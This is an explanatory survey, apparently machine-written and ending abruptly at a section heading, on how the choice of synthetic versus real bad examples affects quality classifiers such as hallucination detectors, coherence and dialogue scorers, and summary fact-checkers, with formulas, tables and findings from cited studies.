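# Training quality classifiers on synthetic bad examples or on real labelled outputs

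## How the choice of bad examples shapes a quality classifier

A quality classifier is a trained model that labels or scores a language model's output (an answer, a summary, a translation, a piece of code) as good or bad. If the classifier is itself a language model, researchers usually call it a judge. Developers train a classifier on good outputs, called positive examples, and bad outputs, called negative examples. Good outputs are easy to find. To get bad ones, developers can collect real model outputs and have someone mark the faulty ones, or they can create synthetic examples by corrupting good text or asking a person or a model to write something wrong. Synthetic examples are cheap to produce in large numbers and are already labelled. But a classifier can distinguish them from good outputs almost perfectly and still miss the errors that language models make in ordinary use.

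Some developers use such a classifier to rank models. Vectara, for example, publishes a leaderboard that compares language models by how often they hallucinate, meaning that they state things the available evidence does not support. Other developers place a classifier between a model and its users to hold back bad outputs. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes using a classifier as a verifier, which chooses among a system's candidate answers, and as a reward model, whose scores steer the training of another model. Overlooked errors do the most harm in a reward model, because it scores them as if they were correct, and training can then make them more common.

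A few measures recur in all of this work. The catch rate (also called recall) is the share of bad outputs that the classifier flags. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on good and on bad examples, so guessing scores 50%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are actually bad. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs in use that are bad. When bad outputs are rare, even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true catches.

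The base rate also determines how much reading it takes to find a real error. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two experts check 1,161 peer reviews from a machine learning conference against the papers under review. They found 20 errors of fact, or about one for every 58 reviews. People wrote those reviews, but finding errors would take just as much reading with a language model that made them equally rarely. RAGTruth is a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. In its question-answering part, the share of faulty answers ranged from 51.2% for Llama-2-7B to 4.4% for GPT-4, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Both models are long out of date, but it is still true that a better model leaves its developers with fewer errors to collect. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes the same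 shortage in machine translation, where it led researchers to manufacture errors.

### Where the text came from and who labelled it

Discussions of "synthetic data" often conflate the origin of a bad output with the origin of its label. Belikova and Rykov (2026) separate the two in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers build and score hallucination benchmarks. They call the origin of the text its provenance and distinguish three kinds.

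A natural negative is an error that a model made while doing its ordinary task and that someone later found and labelled. A semi-natural negative is also a real model error, but researchers set up the conditions to make errors likely. Among the datasets that Belikova and Rykov discuss, PsiloQA withholds the context that a model would need to answer the question, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that models tend to answer wrongly. A synthetic negative is an error that someone created on purpose, either by editing good text or by instructing a person or a model to write one.

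The label for a bad example can come from its construction, since whoever inserted an error knows where it is, or from a person or model that reads the finished text. The source of the label is separate from the provenance of the text. *CORTEX* (2026) uses RAGTruth, which has human labels, and HalluRAG, a set of model answers that GPT-4o labelled. Part of HalluRAG is semi-natural because some of its prompts contained irrelevant passages. People can also write synthetic negatives. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) asked people to write answers by hand, in the style of a language model, and to make sure that each contained a hallucination.

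A classifier may score badly on natural errors because they differ from the errors it was trained on, or because the natural errors are labelled incorrectly. New training examples help only in the first case.

### What the classifier learns

Let p(x) be the probability that a good output is the text x, and let q(x) be the same probability for the negatives in the training set. Suppose the set holds equal numbers of each. A random draw from it then yields x as a good example with probability ½p(x), and x as a bad example with probability ½q(x). Bayes' rule gives the chance that a given x is good:

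P(good | x) = ½p(x) / (½p(x) + ½q(x)) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Training pushes the classifier's score D(x) towards p/(p + q). The usual loss is −log D(x) for a good example and −log(1 − D(x)) for a bad one, so the average loss at x is −½[p log D + q log(1 − D)]. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), so D = p/(p + q).

The result is familiar from noise-contrastive estimation, which models data by training a classifier to tell it from artificial noise. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) gives the general version. If there are ν negatives for every positive, q is multiplied by ν, which *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) treats as one of the design choices. Changing ν raises or lowers all the scores together but does not change which of two outputs ranks higher, because that depends only on p/q.

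The formula does not include r(x), the distribution of real errors. A user wants p/(p + r), which can differ greatly from the formula's result. Suppose confident references to papers that do not exist make up 0.1% of the supposedly good examples, because a few slipped in unnoticed, and 0.001% of the manufactured bad ones, because nobody thought to manufacture them. The ideal classifier gives these references a score of 0.001/0.00101, or 99% good. If they make up 5% of real errors, a classifier trained on real errors would have scored them at 0.001/0.051, or about 2%.

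Where q is zero and p is not, the score p/(p + q) is exactly 1. Where both are zero, the formula gives 0/0 and the training data do not determine a score. The score then depends on how the classifier extrapolates, and a fluent real error usually looks more like good text than like a crude synthetic one. Making more negatives by the same method does not help, because a larger sample from q only brings the classifier closer to p/(p + q).

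Classifiers also face a statistical problem when good text and the training negatives are very different. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this the density chasm. In its experiments, classifiers estimated the ratio p/q of two probability densities well while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, stayed below about 20 nats. When the gap was large enough, the estimates were often badly wrong, and an exponential increase in sample size reduced the error only linearly.

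*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives a simple example with two bell curves of equal width, centred at m and −m. The true log-ratio is a straight line, 2mx. If m is large, finite samples from the two curves do not overlap, and any cut-off in the gap between them classifies the training data without error. The fit then keeps improving as the estimated slope grows towards infinity, even though the true slope is 2m.

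Real errors are near misses, so they are likely to fall in that empty space, where the training data don't determine the boundary. At the extreme, a classifier can separate images from pure noise very accurately without learning anything meaningful about images, as *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) notes. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) notes that an estimator trained to separate one pair of distributions can become inaccurate on inputs from elsewhere. This is a case of distribution shift, in which the inputs a classifier receives in use differ from its training examples.

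### How synthetic negatives go wrong

Synthetic negatives have four typical faults: they can be too easy, they can carry traces of the method used to make them, some are not errors, and the mix of error types can be wrong.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) show the first fault clearly in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They fine-tuned the same small language model as a detector on several datasets and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. The detector reached 99.6% on HaluEval, a benchmark whose wrong answers GPT-3.5 wrote on request. It reached 67.1% on the natural errors in RAGTruth and 66.3% on the team's own set of natural errors. They trained and tested each detector within a single dataset, so these figures compare the difficulty of the tasks and do not measure transfer from synthetic to real errors.

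Part of the gap comes from the base rate. Half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, compared with roughly a third in the natural sets, and F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer. But accuracy also fell, from 99.6% to 87.4% and 72.7%. The usual remedy is to look for hard negatives, which are bad outputs that closely resemble good ones.

HaluEval also contains construction artefacts, which are traces of how the examples were made that a classifier can use instead of judging quality. People wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a detector can succeed by recognising the author. The correct answers are also 11.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter on average, and *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that always picking the shortest candidate scores 95.9. A classifier that only counts the words in each answer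 reaches an AUC of 0.966 on the same data. (AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a random bad example receives a worse score than a random good one; guessing gives 0.5.) In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran a similar check with a simple measure of word overlap. It scored between 0.69 and 0.98 on four benchmarks built from ready-made answers, and about 0.50 on two whose answers came from models responding freely.

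Real labelled outputs also contain shortcuts. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that wrong answers from a Mistral model tended to be longer than right ones, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that RAGTruth's error rate varies a good deal between tasks, so recognising the task helps to predict the label. A link between length and error in a model's own answers persists after deployment for as long as the model and its tasks stay the same, but a contrast between human and machine authorship disappears immediately, because every output is then machine-written.

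Changing the generator is one way to look for artefacts. Lin and colleagues trained a detector on errors that one language model had inserted into reviews and tested it on errors from two other models. F1 changed by only one or two points on average, so the detector probably wasn't relying on the quirks of a single model. But all three models followed the same editing procedure, so any trace the procedure leaves would have been present in all of their errors.

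Some synthetic negatives are mislabelled because the corruption left the text acceptable. Chen and colleagues observe that a model may fail to hallucinate when prompted to, and that the supposedly good examples may contain real errors. If a random tenth of the negatives are really ordinary good text, then q in the formula above includes 0.1p, and the best score that good text can reach drops from 1 to 1/1.1, or 0.91. This lowers the scores but doesn't change the ranking. Mislabelled negatives do harm when they cluster. An editing rule that keeps producing the same harmless rewording can make that rewording more common among the negatives than among the positives, and the classifier will then flag good sentences that contain it. To guard against this, Lin and colleagues use a model to compare each edited sentence with the original, and discard edits that left the meaning unchanged.

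Anyone who creates synthetic errors has to choose which types to include, and the list is always incomplete. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), which trains code-completion models on four types of invented error, lists real types that the four leave out, including off-by-one errors (such as a loop that runs once too often) and misuse of the commands that let parts of a program run concurrently. Real errors can also occur together. *OptArgus* (2026), on language models that turn business problems into mathematical ones, notes that a single natural output may contain several interacting errors, whereas each of its injected examples contains one.

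### A worked example

The mix of error types in the bad examples can, by itself, do a lot of damage to a classifier. For example, the developers of a hypothetical classifier might create bad examples with mostly wrong numbers, some wrong names and no faulty inferences, while the model they want to monitor makes a different mix of errors.

| Error type | Share of synthetic errors | Share of real errors | Catch rate |
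|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 80% | 10% | 95% |
| Wrong name | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Faulty inference | 0% | 60% | 15% |

On synthetic errors, the overall catch rate is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%. On real errors, it is 0.10 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.60 × 15% = 36.5%. The classifier's catch rate for each error type is the same in both calculations, so the overall rates differ only because the mix of error types differs.

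Now suppose that the false alarm rate is 5% and the base rate 10%. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are bad and 900 are good. The classifier flags an average of 36.5 bad outputs and 45 good ones, so its precision is 36.5/81.5, about 45%. Based on their synthetic test, the developers would have expected 88/133, about 66%. The classifier falls even further short as a filter. The developers would have expected about 1.4% of the outputs that pass to be bad, but the true figure is 6.9%, not far below the original 10%. Balanced accuracy is about 66% instead of the expected 91.5%. A modest sample of labelled real outputs would reveal the shortfall and let the developers correct it.

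In the peer-review study, the mix of bad examples did no visible harm, and most of the drop in precision came from the low base rate of errors in real reviews. Lin and colleagues trained their strongest detector only on synthetic errors. On synthetic test reviews, about half of which contained an error, it had a precision of 87% and a catch rate of 85%. On the 1,161 real reviews, it caught all 20 errors but also flagged 252 of the 1,141 sound reviews, a false alarm rate of 22.1%. Only 20 of its 272 flags were right, a precision of about 7%.

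Twenty errors are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely, because a detector that catches 85% in the long run would still catch all 20 about 4% of the time. The synthetic training did help, since the same model without it caught 19 of the 20 with a false alarm rate of 29.5%. But Claude Opus 4.7, prompted but not specially trained, caught 17 and raised just three false alarms. Its precision was 85%, which makes it the far better detector for anyone who has to read the flagged reviews.

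### How real labels go wrong

Collecting natural negatives avoids the problem of a manufactured q, but the labels are expensive and less reliable than they look. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds, and afterwards an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The team therefore collected up to six votes on each example.

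Labels from a model cost much less, and on this dataset a model's labels were 74.9% accurate, close to a single trained person. Using them for evaluation is risky, however. One prompted judge scored an F1 of 0.929 against the model's labels but 0.692 against the human ones, presumably because the judge and the labeller made many of the same mistakes. Model labels can also be biased in one direction. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth with answers from three newer models and uses a larger model to mark the hallucinations. The paper's own check of a sample found that the labeller's main fault was marking too much, and that clear misses were rare.

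In some fields even experts disagree about which outputs are bad, so a classifier trained on their labels partly learns the opinions of whoever did the labelling. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to mark factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on a section about 85% of the time, but nearly all of that agreement was on sections that both considered fine. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.15. Medical experts then reviewed the disputed sections. When two experts judged the same section, they disagreed in 22 of 114 cases.

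Annotators also miss errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers re-annotated 408 RAGTruth examples, the number of marked error passages rose from 86 to 865. Some of that increase may reflect a stricter definition of an error. But two of the paper's authors also checked RAGTruth's full test set, reviewing the cases where a model disagreed with the original label, and still found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels showed. Missed errors in the training data are counted as positives, which raises p(x) for outputs the classifier should flag, and those in the test data make correct flags look like false alarms.

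Even accurate labels become outdated as models improve. Singh and colleagues trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers, using answers from older and weaker models, and then tested them on answers from newer and stronger ones. On their set of mathematics problems, where a known solution settles which answer is right, judges built from every combination of three base models and three training methods did worse on the newer answers. Retraining on newer answers improved results on the same test by up to 7.6 percentage points, so the drop cannot be explained entirely by stronger models' answers being harder to judge. Developers who rely on real labels therefore have to keep collecting them, and errors become rarer as models improve.

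## Coherence and dialogue scorers trained on shuffled or unrelated text

The simplest way to make a bad example is to put good text in the wrong place. Developers of coherence scorers shuffle the sentences of an article, and developers of dialogue scorers pair a conversation with a reply from another conversation. These negatives take very little effort to produce and are among the crudest available.

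### Shuffled articles

In a coherent text, each sentence follows naturally from the ones before it. In the 2000s, Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata proposed training and testing coherence scorers without human labels, by shuffling an article's sentences at random and having the scorer distinguish the original from the shuffled copy. Their scorer, the entity grid, records whether each person or thing in a text is the subject, the object, in some other role or absent in each sentence, and learns which transitions between sentences are typical of original articles. A ten-sentence article has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so even short articles can supply many negative examples.

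Training usually works on pairs. If f is the scorer's output, the loss for an article and one shuffled copy is

max(0, τ − f(original) + f(shuffled))

Once the original scores higher by at least τ, the loss is zero and the pair no longer contributes to training.

Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, tested whether scorers trained on shuffled text could judge the output of real systems. They trained five scorers, from a version of the entity grid to the two best neural models of the time, on 1,378 Wall Street Journal articles with 20 shuffles of each. They then tested the scorers on 20,680 pairs from an annual machine translation competition, each with a human and a machine translation of the same news text. A scorer was supposed to rate the human translation higher, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also retrained the scorers on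 28,985 such pairs from earlier years of the competition and repeated the test.

| Scorer | Original or shuffled article | Human or machine translation | Human or machine translation, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.60% | 51.75% | 48.74% |
| Neural entity grid | 84.36% | 54.75% | 52.58% |
| Lexicalised neural entity grid | 88.51% | 49.34% | 56.84% |
| Transferable neural model | 91.77% | 48.67% | 57.65% |
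| Unified neural model | 93.19% | 43.36% | 77.35% |

Before retraining, the two best scorers on shuffled articles were the two worst on translations. The unified model's 43.36% is too far below 50% to be chance over so many pairs, so the model must have systematically scored machine translations higher than human ones. Mohiuddin and colleagues point out that translation systems mostly work one sentence at a time. The human and machine versions therefore have their sentences in the same order, and sentence order was the only difference between good and bad examples in training.

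Retraining helped three of the scorers and slightly hurt the other two. All five then ranked in the same order as they had on the shuffled articles. The unified model seems to have been the most capable learner from the start, but what it had learned from the shuffled articles was of no use for translations.

The test assumes that the human translation is the more coherent one. Earlier studies had found this for whole documents, and the team checked it by asking three people to rank three versions of each of 100 four-sentence passages, including the human translation. The participants chose the human version with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.84, which supports the assumption. However, a sample passage from the study contains untranslated and garbled words, so the participants may have been reacting to bad translation as much as to incoherence.

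The same problem affects the retrained scorers, which could succeed by recognising machine translation. Retraining changed how well each scorer's rankings of different machine translations agreed with people's rankings by no more than about 0.05. The unified model's agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.83, so its 34-point gain in the table may overstate how much better it became at choosing between two machine outputs, which is what a developer would want it for.

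Summaries avoid this difficulty because people compared or rated them directly. On summaries made by copying sentences from news articles, the unified and transferable models agreed least with human judgements (0.35 and 0.38), and the older neural entity grid agreed most (0.70). On summaries that systems generated in new wording, the plain entity grid reached 0.71 and the unified model 0.68, but that comparison used only 60 pairs.

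### Harder shuffles and invented sentences

If random shuffles are too easy, a scorer can be trained on the hardest ones, a technique called hard negative mining. *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin, 2021) drew 50 shuffles of each article, scored them with the current model, and trained on the five it rated most coherent. Repeating this selection throughout training made the negatives harder as the scorer improved. Hard negative mining alone made training unstable, so the researchers had to add a second copy of the network whose weights were a slowly moving average of the first's.

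One test on natural errors used 12,000 pairs of summaries from 16 systems, which experts had rated for coherence, and measured how often the scorer ranked the higher-rated summary first. The older unified model scored 46.28%. A scorer built on XLNet, a stronger pretrained language model, reached 64.83% with ordinary random shuffles. Comparing each article with five shuffles at once instead of one raised this to 66.93%, and adding mining and the second network raised it to 67.19%. The last gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. Nearly all of the improvement came from switching to XLNet. Every fully trained XLNet version scored above 98% on shuffled articles.

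Mining probably added so little because it only selects among shuffles, which changes how often the scorer sees each wrong order but introduces no other kind of error. Jwalapuram and colleagues also found that changing the kind of error can help on one sort of real text and hurt on another. They trained the same scorer on CNN articles with either shuffled sentences or a single intruding sentence from a different article. Shuffles worked better for the summaries (66.63% against 57.85%). Intruders worked slightly better for story continuations by four language models, where agreement with human judges was 0.502 against 0.483. The team suggests that summaries of one article arrange the same content differently, whereas a language model continuing a story is more likely to drift off the subject.

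In *CoUDA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of error and had a model write the intruding sentences. They removed a sentence from the middle of a passage and trained a generator to fill the gap. When the generator was given the text on both sides, it often wrote a sentence that fitted, so the passage was still good. They therefore gave it only the text before the gap or only the text after it, so that the new sentence fitted one side but usually clashed with the other. A separate scorer discarded replacements that were too obviously wrong.

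Their test also used expert ratings of real summaries. For summaries of the same article, the scorer's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.563 when it was trained on shuffles alone and 0.600 when it was trained on shuffles and generated sentences. Adding intruders chosen by a simple word-overlap rule to the shuffles raised the correlation only to 0.566. GPT-4, prompted to grade coherence, reached 0.582. Better negatives gave a modest gain, but in this test mislabelled negatives did much more damage than easy ones. When Zhu and colleagues trained only on generated sentences and gave the generator the whole passage, the correlation was 0.302, more than 20 points lower than with the restricted view.

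### Replies from other conversations

A dialogue scorer estimates whether a proposed reply fits a conversation. Comparing the reply with a single reference answer works badly because most remarks have many acceptable replies. Developers therefore train scorers to distinguish the reply someone actually gave from replies drawn at random from other conversations.

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) examines what scorers learn when random replies serve as bad examples. Random replies are sometimes suitable by chance. Annotators checked 500 and confirmed that 95% were irrelevant, so about 5% were mislabelled. A larger problem is that random replies are usually off topic, so a scorer can do well by checking only whether the reply shares a topic with the conversation. The researchers trained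 their own scorer, DEB, on 727 million Reddit exchanges and then on everyday English conversations. When they jumbled the words of good replies, DEB still accepted 69.3% of them, compared with 87.9% of the originals.

To test scorers on harder examples, the team built DailyDialog++. Annotators read a conversation, picked some of its words, and wrote irrelevant replies that used those words or related ones. In one conversation, a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, and an annotator's reply begins "Push up the window". Two other annotators checked each reply and corrected or removed any that might pass as an answer, and another person made a final check. The dataset has five such replies for each of 11,429 conversations.

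Five scorers trained with random replies as the bad examples were 73% to 88% accurate when tested on random bad replies, but only 60% to 69% accurate when people had written the bad replies. The accuracy of one scorer, DEB, fell from 88.29% to 66.75% because it caught only 45.6% of the human-written irrelevant replies. Training DEB on both kinds of bad reply raised its accuracy on the human-written ones to 92.65% without lowering its accuracy on the random ones. Adding human-written irrelevant replies for 100 conversations, about 1% of those available, raised the share it caught from 45.6% to 70.85%.

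Replacing random replies with human-written negatives worked less well than adding human-written negatives to them. One scorer trained only on human-written negatives reached 87.67% on negatives of that kind, but its score on random replies fell from 74.67% to 60.49%. A scorer can evidently get better at detecting misused words while getting worse at detecting a change of subject.

The human-written replies are still synthetic, and a dialogue system is unlikely to answer a boast about push-ups with a remark about a window. The team also collected human ratings of 500 replies from five real dialogue systems and compared them with the scores of four scorers trained on random negatives. The rank correlations ran from 0.009 for the weakest scorer to 0.523 for DEB. The scorers ranked in the same order on the easy test, which uses random replies, but on the hard test a scorer with a correlation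 of 0.256 came slightly ahead of DEB. Four scorers, which also differ in size and training, are too few to establish which test better predicts agreement with human ratings, but a harder synthetic test is clearly not always more realistic.

### Harder replies

Sai and colleagues did not report whether training on human-written negatives improved the match with ratings of real replies. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) made that comparison in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* and added two cheaper ways to make hard negatives. They first listed the errors they saw in dialogue systems' replies and in the human-written negatives, including wrong people or things, wrong times, contradictions, poor grammar and remarks that belonged to the other speaker.

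Their mask-and-fill method blanks out parts of a suitable reply and has a language model fill the blanks, given a different conversation as context. For example, "I enjoyed a lot at the hotel" might become "I enjoyed a lot at the marriage". To avoid producing another good reply, the method bars the original words, makes closely related words much less likely, and discards results that changed too little. The keyword-guided method has a language model write a new reply to a different conversation, but the reply must include words from the original conversation or words related to them. The reply then sounds on topic in the original conversation without answering what the speaker said.

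The team trained the same BERT-based scorer with each kind of negative example, always mixed with random replies. One test used the human-written irrelevant replies from DailyDialog++. The other used 1,500 replies with human quality ratings, 1,400 of them from real dialogue systems.

| Negatives added to random replies | Accuracy on human-written irrelevant replies | Correlation with ratings of mostly real replies (Pearson) | Rank correlation with the same ratings (Spearman) |
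|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| Rule-based edits (swapped names, numbers, negations) | 77.23% | 0.324 | 0.388 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.45% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Keyword-guided | 87.02% | 0.382 | 0.401 |
| Human-written | 91.22% | 0.348 | 0.371 |

Harder negatives helped on real replies, but much less than the first column suggests. A correlation of 0.382 leaves about 85% of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Training on human-written negatives gave the best results on the synthetic test, which came from the same annotators and instructions, but keyword-guided negatives did best on real replies. Rule-based edits brought no gain on the synthetic test, so a developer who relied on it would have dropped them, but they gave the second-best rank correlation with human ratings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that real systems often produce the inconsistencies and contradictions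 that these edits imitate, and that people find it hard to invent errors in the same proportions as models make them.

In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) replaced the annotators with GPT-3. They showed the model two conversations with human-written irrelevant replies, then a new conversation, and asked for five irrelevant replies containing keywords from the new one. When they asked for "negative" replies instead of "irrelevant" ones, GPT-3 wrote gloomy replies. The method cost about three cents per conversation, roughly a tenth of the price of human writers, and worked almost as well with a pool of nine example conversations as with more than 9,000.

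A BERT-based model had to pick the good reply from six candidates; the other five were irrelevant replies written by people. It succeeded 67.4% of the time when trained on random negatives, 93.7% with GPT-3's negatives, and 95.4% with human-written ones. But the examples in GPT-3's prompt came from the same dataset as the test replies, so GPT-3 was imitating the style of the test replies. When the wrong candidates were random replies, the success rate hardly changed (86.5% and 86.7%). A second dataset also used a constructed test, in which one of the wrong candidates was a line copied from the conversation. Lee and colleagues did not test on errors made by dialogue systems, so their results cannot show how much of the gain would remain in real use.

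Their quality check found that harder negatives are more likely to be acceptable replies by mistake. Human reviewers judged that 4.2% of the replies GPT-3 wrote to be irrelevant were acceptable, compared with 2.4% for mask-and-fill and 1.4% for human writers. Another 43.6% of GPT-3's replies were no harder than random ones.

### Dialogue evaluation since 2025

Large language models can now grade a conversation from a prompt, without any negative examples, so recent work often uses a trained scorer only as a supplement. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two because they make different mistakes. On DailyDialog++, GPT-4 caught 97.40% of the human-written irrelevant replies but accepted only 80.43% of the good ones. A small classifier trained on that dataset's negatives caught 90.28% and accepted 91.83%. DRE puts the small classifier's result into the large model's prompt,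 then uses it again to adjust the large model's score. With Claude 3 as the large model, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.670 to 0.753.

The rated replies came from the same pools of good and deliberately irrelevant replies as the training data, although native speakers had revised them. For two of the three datasets, GPT-4 had written both the good and the bad replies. The correlations therefore cannot be compared with those for real systems' replies in the table above. They probably overstate how well the method works, because a deliberately irrelevant reply is easier to recognise as bad than a slightly poor one.

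*LLM-Rubric* (2025) takes its bad examples from real systems instead. Five language-model systems with different levels of access to the relevant documents produced 250 conversations of varying quality, and 24 human judges gave them 741 ratings. The examples are semi-natural because the researchers arranged for some systems to do worse.

Human labels are still needed when a prompted judge replaces a scorer trained on synthetic data, because the judge can be wrong too. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the strongest judge was Claude Opus 4.5, but on a sample of 50 its scores correlated with human labels at only 0.34 for a speaker's intentions and 0.35 for style. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compared a prompted judge with people on 360 conversations between simulated users and coding agents. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence.

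Constructed negatives remain common as tests. *RankJudge* (2026) uses deliberately worsened conversations to rank 21 language model judges, and *Skeleton-based Coherence Modeling in Narratives* (2026) still evaluates its scorer on shuffled stories. Shuffling is well suited to the narrower purpose of checking that a coherence measure responds to sentence order and not just to the words, because it leaves every word count unchanged. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) uses it this way.

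## Summary fact-checkers trained on rule-edited sentences

A summary fact-checker reads an article and a summary of it, and decides whether the article supports everything in the summary. Developers have trained these checkers on bad examples that are wrong in only a word or two, which are subtler than a shuffled article or a random reply. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023, when the checkers were small models and most of the summaries came from systems that language models have since replaced. The scores are out of date, but the experiments compare kinds of training data unusually directly.

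### FactCC's editing rules

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, introduced FactCC, a checker trained entirely on sentences from news articles and edited copies of them. Human labels were hard to get. When the team tried to collect them from crowd workers, the workers disagreed too often for the labels to be reliable. The team therefore made its training data from unlabelled CNN and Daily Mail articles:

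1. Pick a random sentence from an article. The article supports it by definition, so it is a positive example.
2. Translate the sentence into another language and back. This usually rewords it without changing the meaning, which gives a second positive example.
3. Edit each positive example to make negative ones. One edit replaces a name with another name from the same article, and one does the same with numbers and dates. Another swaps a pronoun for a different one of the same grammatical type. The last adds or removes a "not".
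4. Repeat or delete a few random words in good and bad examples alike, because summarizers of the time made such slips.

For example, "Snow was predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted later in the weekend for Atlanta". The team chose the edits after studying summarizers' errors, which were mostly wrong names, numbers and pronouns.

FactCC was trained on about a million examples, half of them negative. On 503 summary sentences that the team had labelled, drawn from ten systems, its balanced accuracy was 74.15%. The same underlying model scored 51.51% and 52.07% when trained on one or the other of two large human-written datasets for related tasks, so synthetic errors in text from the target domain were more useful than human-written examples of a different kind. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved summaries that defied common sense, which people spot easily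 but which are hard to produce with an editing rule.

### Synthetic training data against human labels

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, used two news datasets to test how well this kind of training carries over to real errors. The first pairs CNN and Daily Mail articles with summaries of several sentences that stay close to the article's wording. The second, XSum, pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that reword and condense heavily.

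They made synthetic training data for both collections in two ways. For the first, they applied FactCC's editing rules and used about 50,000 examples per collection. For the second, they had a paraphrasing model rewrite each reference summary and took its tenth-best version, assuming that any new information in such a poor paraphrase was probably wrong. This gave 40,000 examples per collection.

Goyal and Durrett also had 2,500 XSum summaries in which human annotators had highlighted every word the article did not support. They trained on 2,000 of these and tested on the other 500. Four systems had written most of the summaries, and the BBC had written the rest.

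The researchers compared three classifiers. The whole-summary classifier gives each summary a single label. The arc classifier checks each pair of grammatically linked words, called a dependency arc. If a summary wrongly says seven games were arrested, the link between "seven" and "games" may be correct, but the link between "arrested" and "games" is wrong. A summary counts as wrong if any of its links is wrong. The weak arc classifier has the same design as the arc classifier but learns only from labels for whole summaries.

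In the table, the figure before each arrow is accuracy on unseen synthetic examples made the same way as the training data. The figure after it is balanced accuracy on real summaries with human labels.

| Training data | Whole-summary classifier | Arc classifier | Weak arc classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, rule edits | 96.4% → 72.3% | 95.4% → 76.7% | 94.8% → 75.2% |
| CNN/Daily Mail, poor paraphrases | 91.2% → 64.4% | 97.3% → 72.1% | 97.8% → 71.1% |
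| XSum, rule edits | 96.1% → 50.9% | 94.3% → 51.2% | 95.3% → 53.6% |
| XSum, poor paraphrases | 97.9% → 54.2% | 97.1% → 53.0% | 95.9% → 51.6% |
| XSum, 2,000 human labels | 65.6% | 78.7% | 70.9% |

Every classifier trained on synthetic examples scored above 90% on synthetic errors. On real CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the scores fell to between 64% and 77%, and on XSum they were barely better than guessing. Classifiers trained on the 2,000 human labels did far better on XSum than those trained on 40,000 or more synthetic examples.

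Even the CNN/Daily Mail scores benefited from real labels, because Goyal and Durrett used a separate set of human-labelled summaries to choose which version of the classifier to keep from training. Accuracy on real summaries varied widely during training while accuracy on synthetic examples stayed high, so a developer with only synthetic data could not have identified the better versions.

### Why the errors did not match

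To explain the gap, Goyal and Durrett sorted errors by hand, recording whether each concerned a name or number, an event, or some other phrase. They also recorded whether the summarizer had misused information from the article (an intrinsic error) or added something new (an extrinsic error). The sorting was somewhat subjective. On 50 summaries that both annotated, they agreed 74% of the time on which words were wrong.

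In 100 XSum summaries by BART, a leading system at the time, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. On CNN/Daily Mail, only about 14% of summaries contained any error, and most of the errors were events misdescribed when sentences were shortened or merged. One summary said two boys were "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

FactCC's rules produce few errors of either kind. A name swap takes its replacement from the same article, so it never introduces a person or place that the article doesn't mention. The rule-edited examples included some garbled events, but pronoun swaps produced nearly all of them.

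The good examples are probably a second cause of the XSum failure. Both synthetic methods start from reference summaries and assume they are correct. But an XSum reference summary is the article's first sentence, which the dataset's makers removed from the text, and it often contains facts missing from the rest of the article. Goyal and Durrett cite an earlier finding that about 75% of these summaries contain unsupported information. Most of the supposedly good examples therefore contained the kind of error the classifiers were meant to catch. In the formula p/(p + q), p was high for invented details and q was low, so training taught the classifiers to accept such details. The human labels corrected the good examples as well as the bad ones, so the improvement can't be due only to better negatives.

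### Why marking the wrong words helped

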